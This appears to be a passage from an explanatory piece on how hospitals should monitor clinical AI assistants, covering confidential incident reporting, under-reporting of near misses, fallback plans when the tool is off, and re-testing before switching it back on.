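Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) have published guidance together. According to National Law Review, it encourages hospitals to report unsafe recommendations and near misses confidentially, through the channels they already use for other safety incidents. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* adds that hospitals should name the people responsible for monitoring and keep in touch with the vendor about changes in performance.

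Reports are a poor way to count errors. In the UK, people who responded to the National Commission's call for evidence complained of under-reporting and said that many staff didn't know about the Yellow Card scheme for reporting problems with medicines and devices, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*. Near misses are especially likely to go unreported. A doctor who notices that the assistant has left out a clot orders the scan and moves on to the next patient. A "tool was wrong" button that automatically saved the output and the software version would let her report the error in a second. Staff will keep pressing it only if they hear what happened as a result.

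Finally, the hospital needs a plan for working without the tool, whether it has paused the tool itself or lost it to a cyber-attack. For the assistant, the plan could be a printed card with the triage nurse's questions about clots, and a rule that doctors write their own list of diagnoses. Staff also need to know at once when the tool is off, so that nobody takes a missing warning as reassurance. The plan must cover staffing too. If AI drafts save each doctor 90 minutes a shift and managers have filled that time with patients, each doctor will be 90 minutes short on the day the software fails. A rehearsal on a quiet afternoon would reveal this shortfall, and regular audits of doctors' unaided skill would show whether they could still work without the tool.

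Before switching a paused tool back on, the hospital should run it silently again and check the cases that caused the pause. If the tool still omits the same clots, the hospital should keep it off for those patients.
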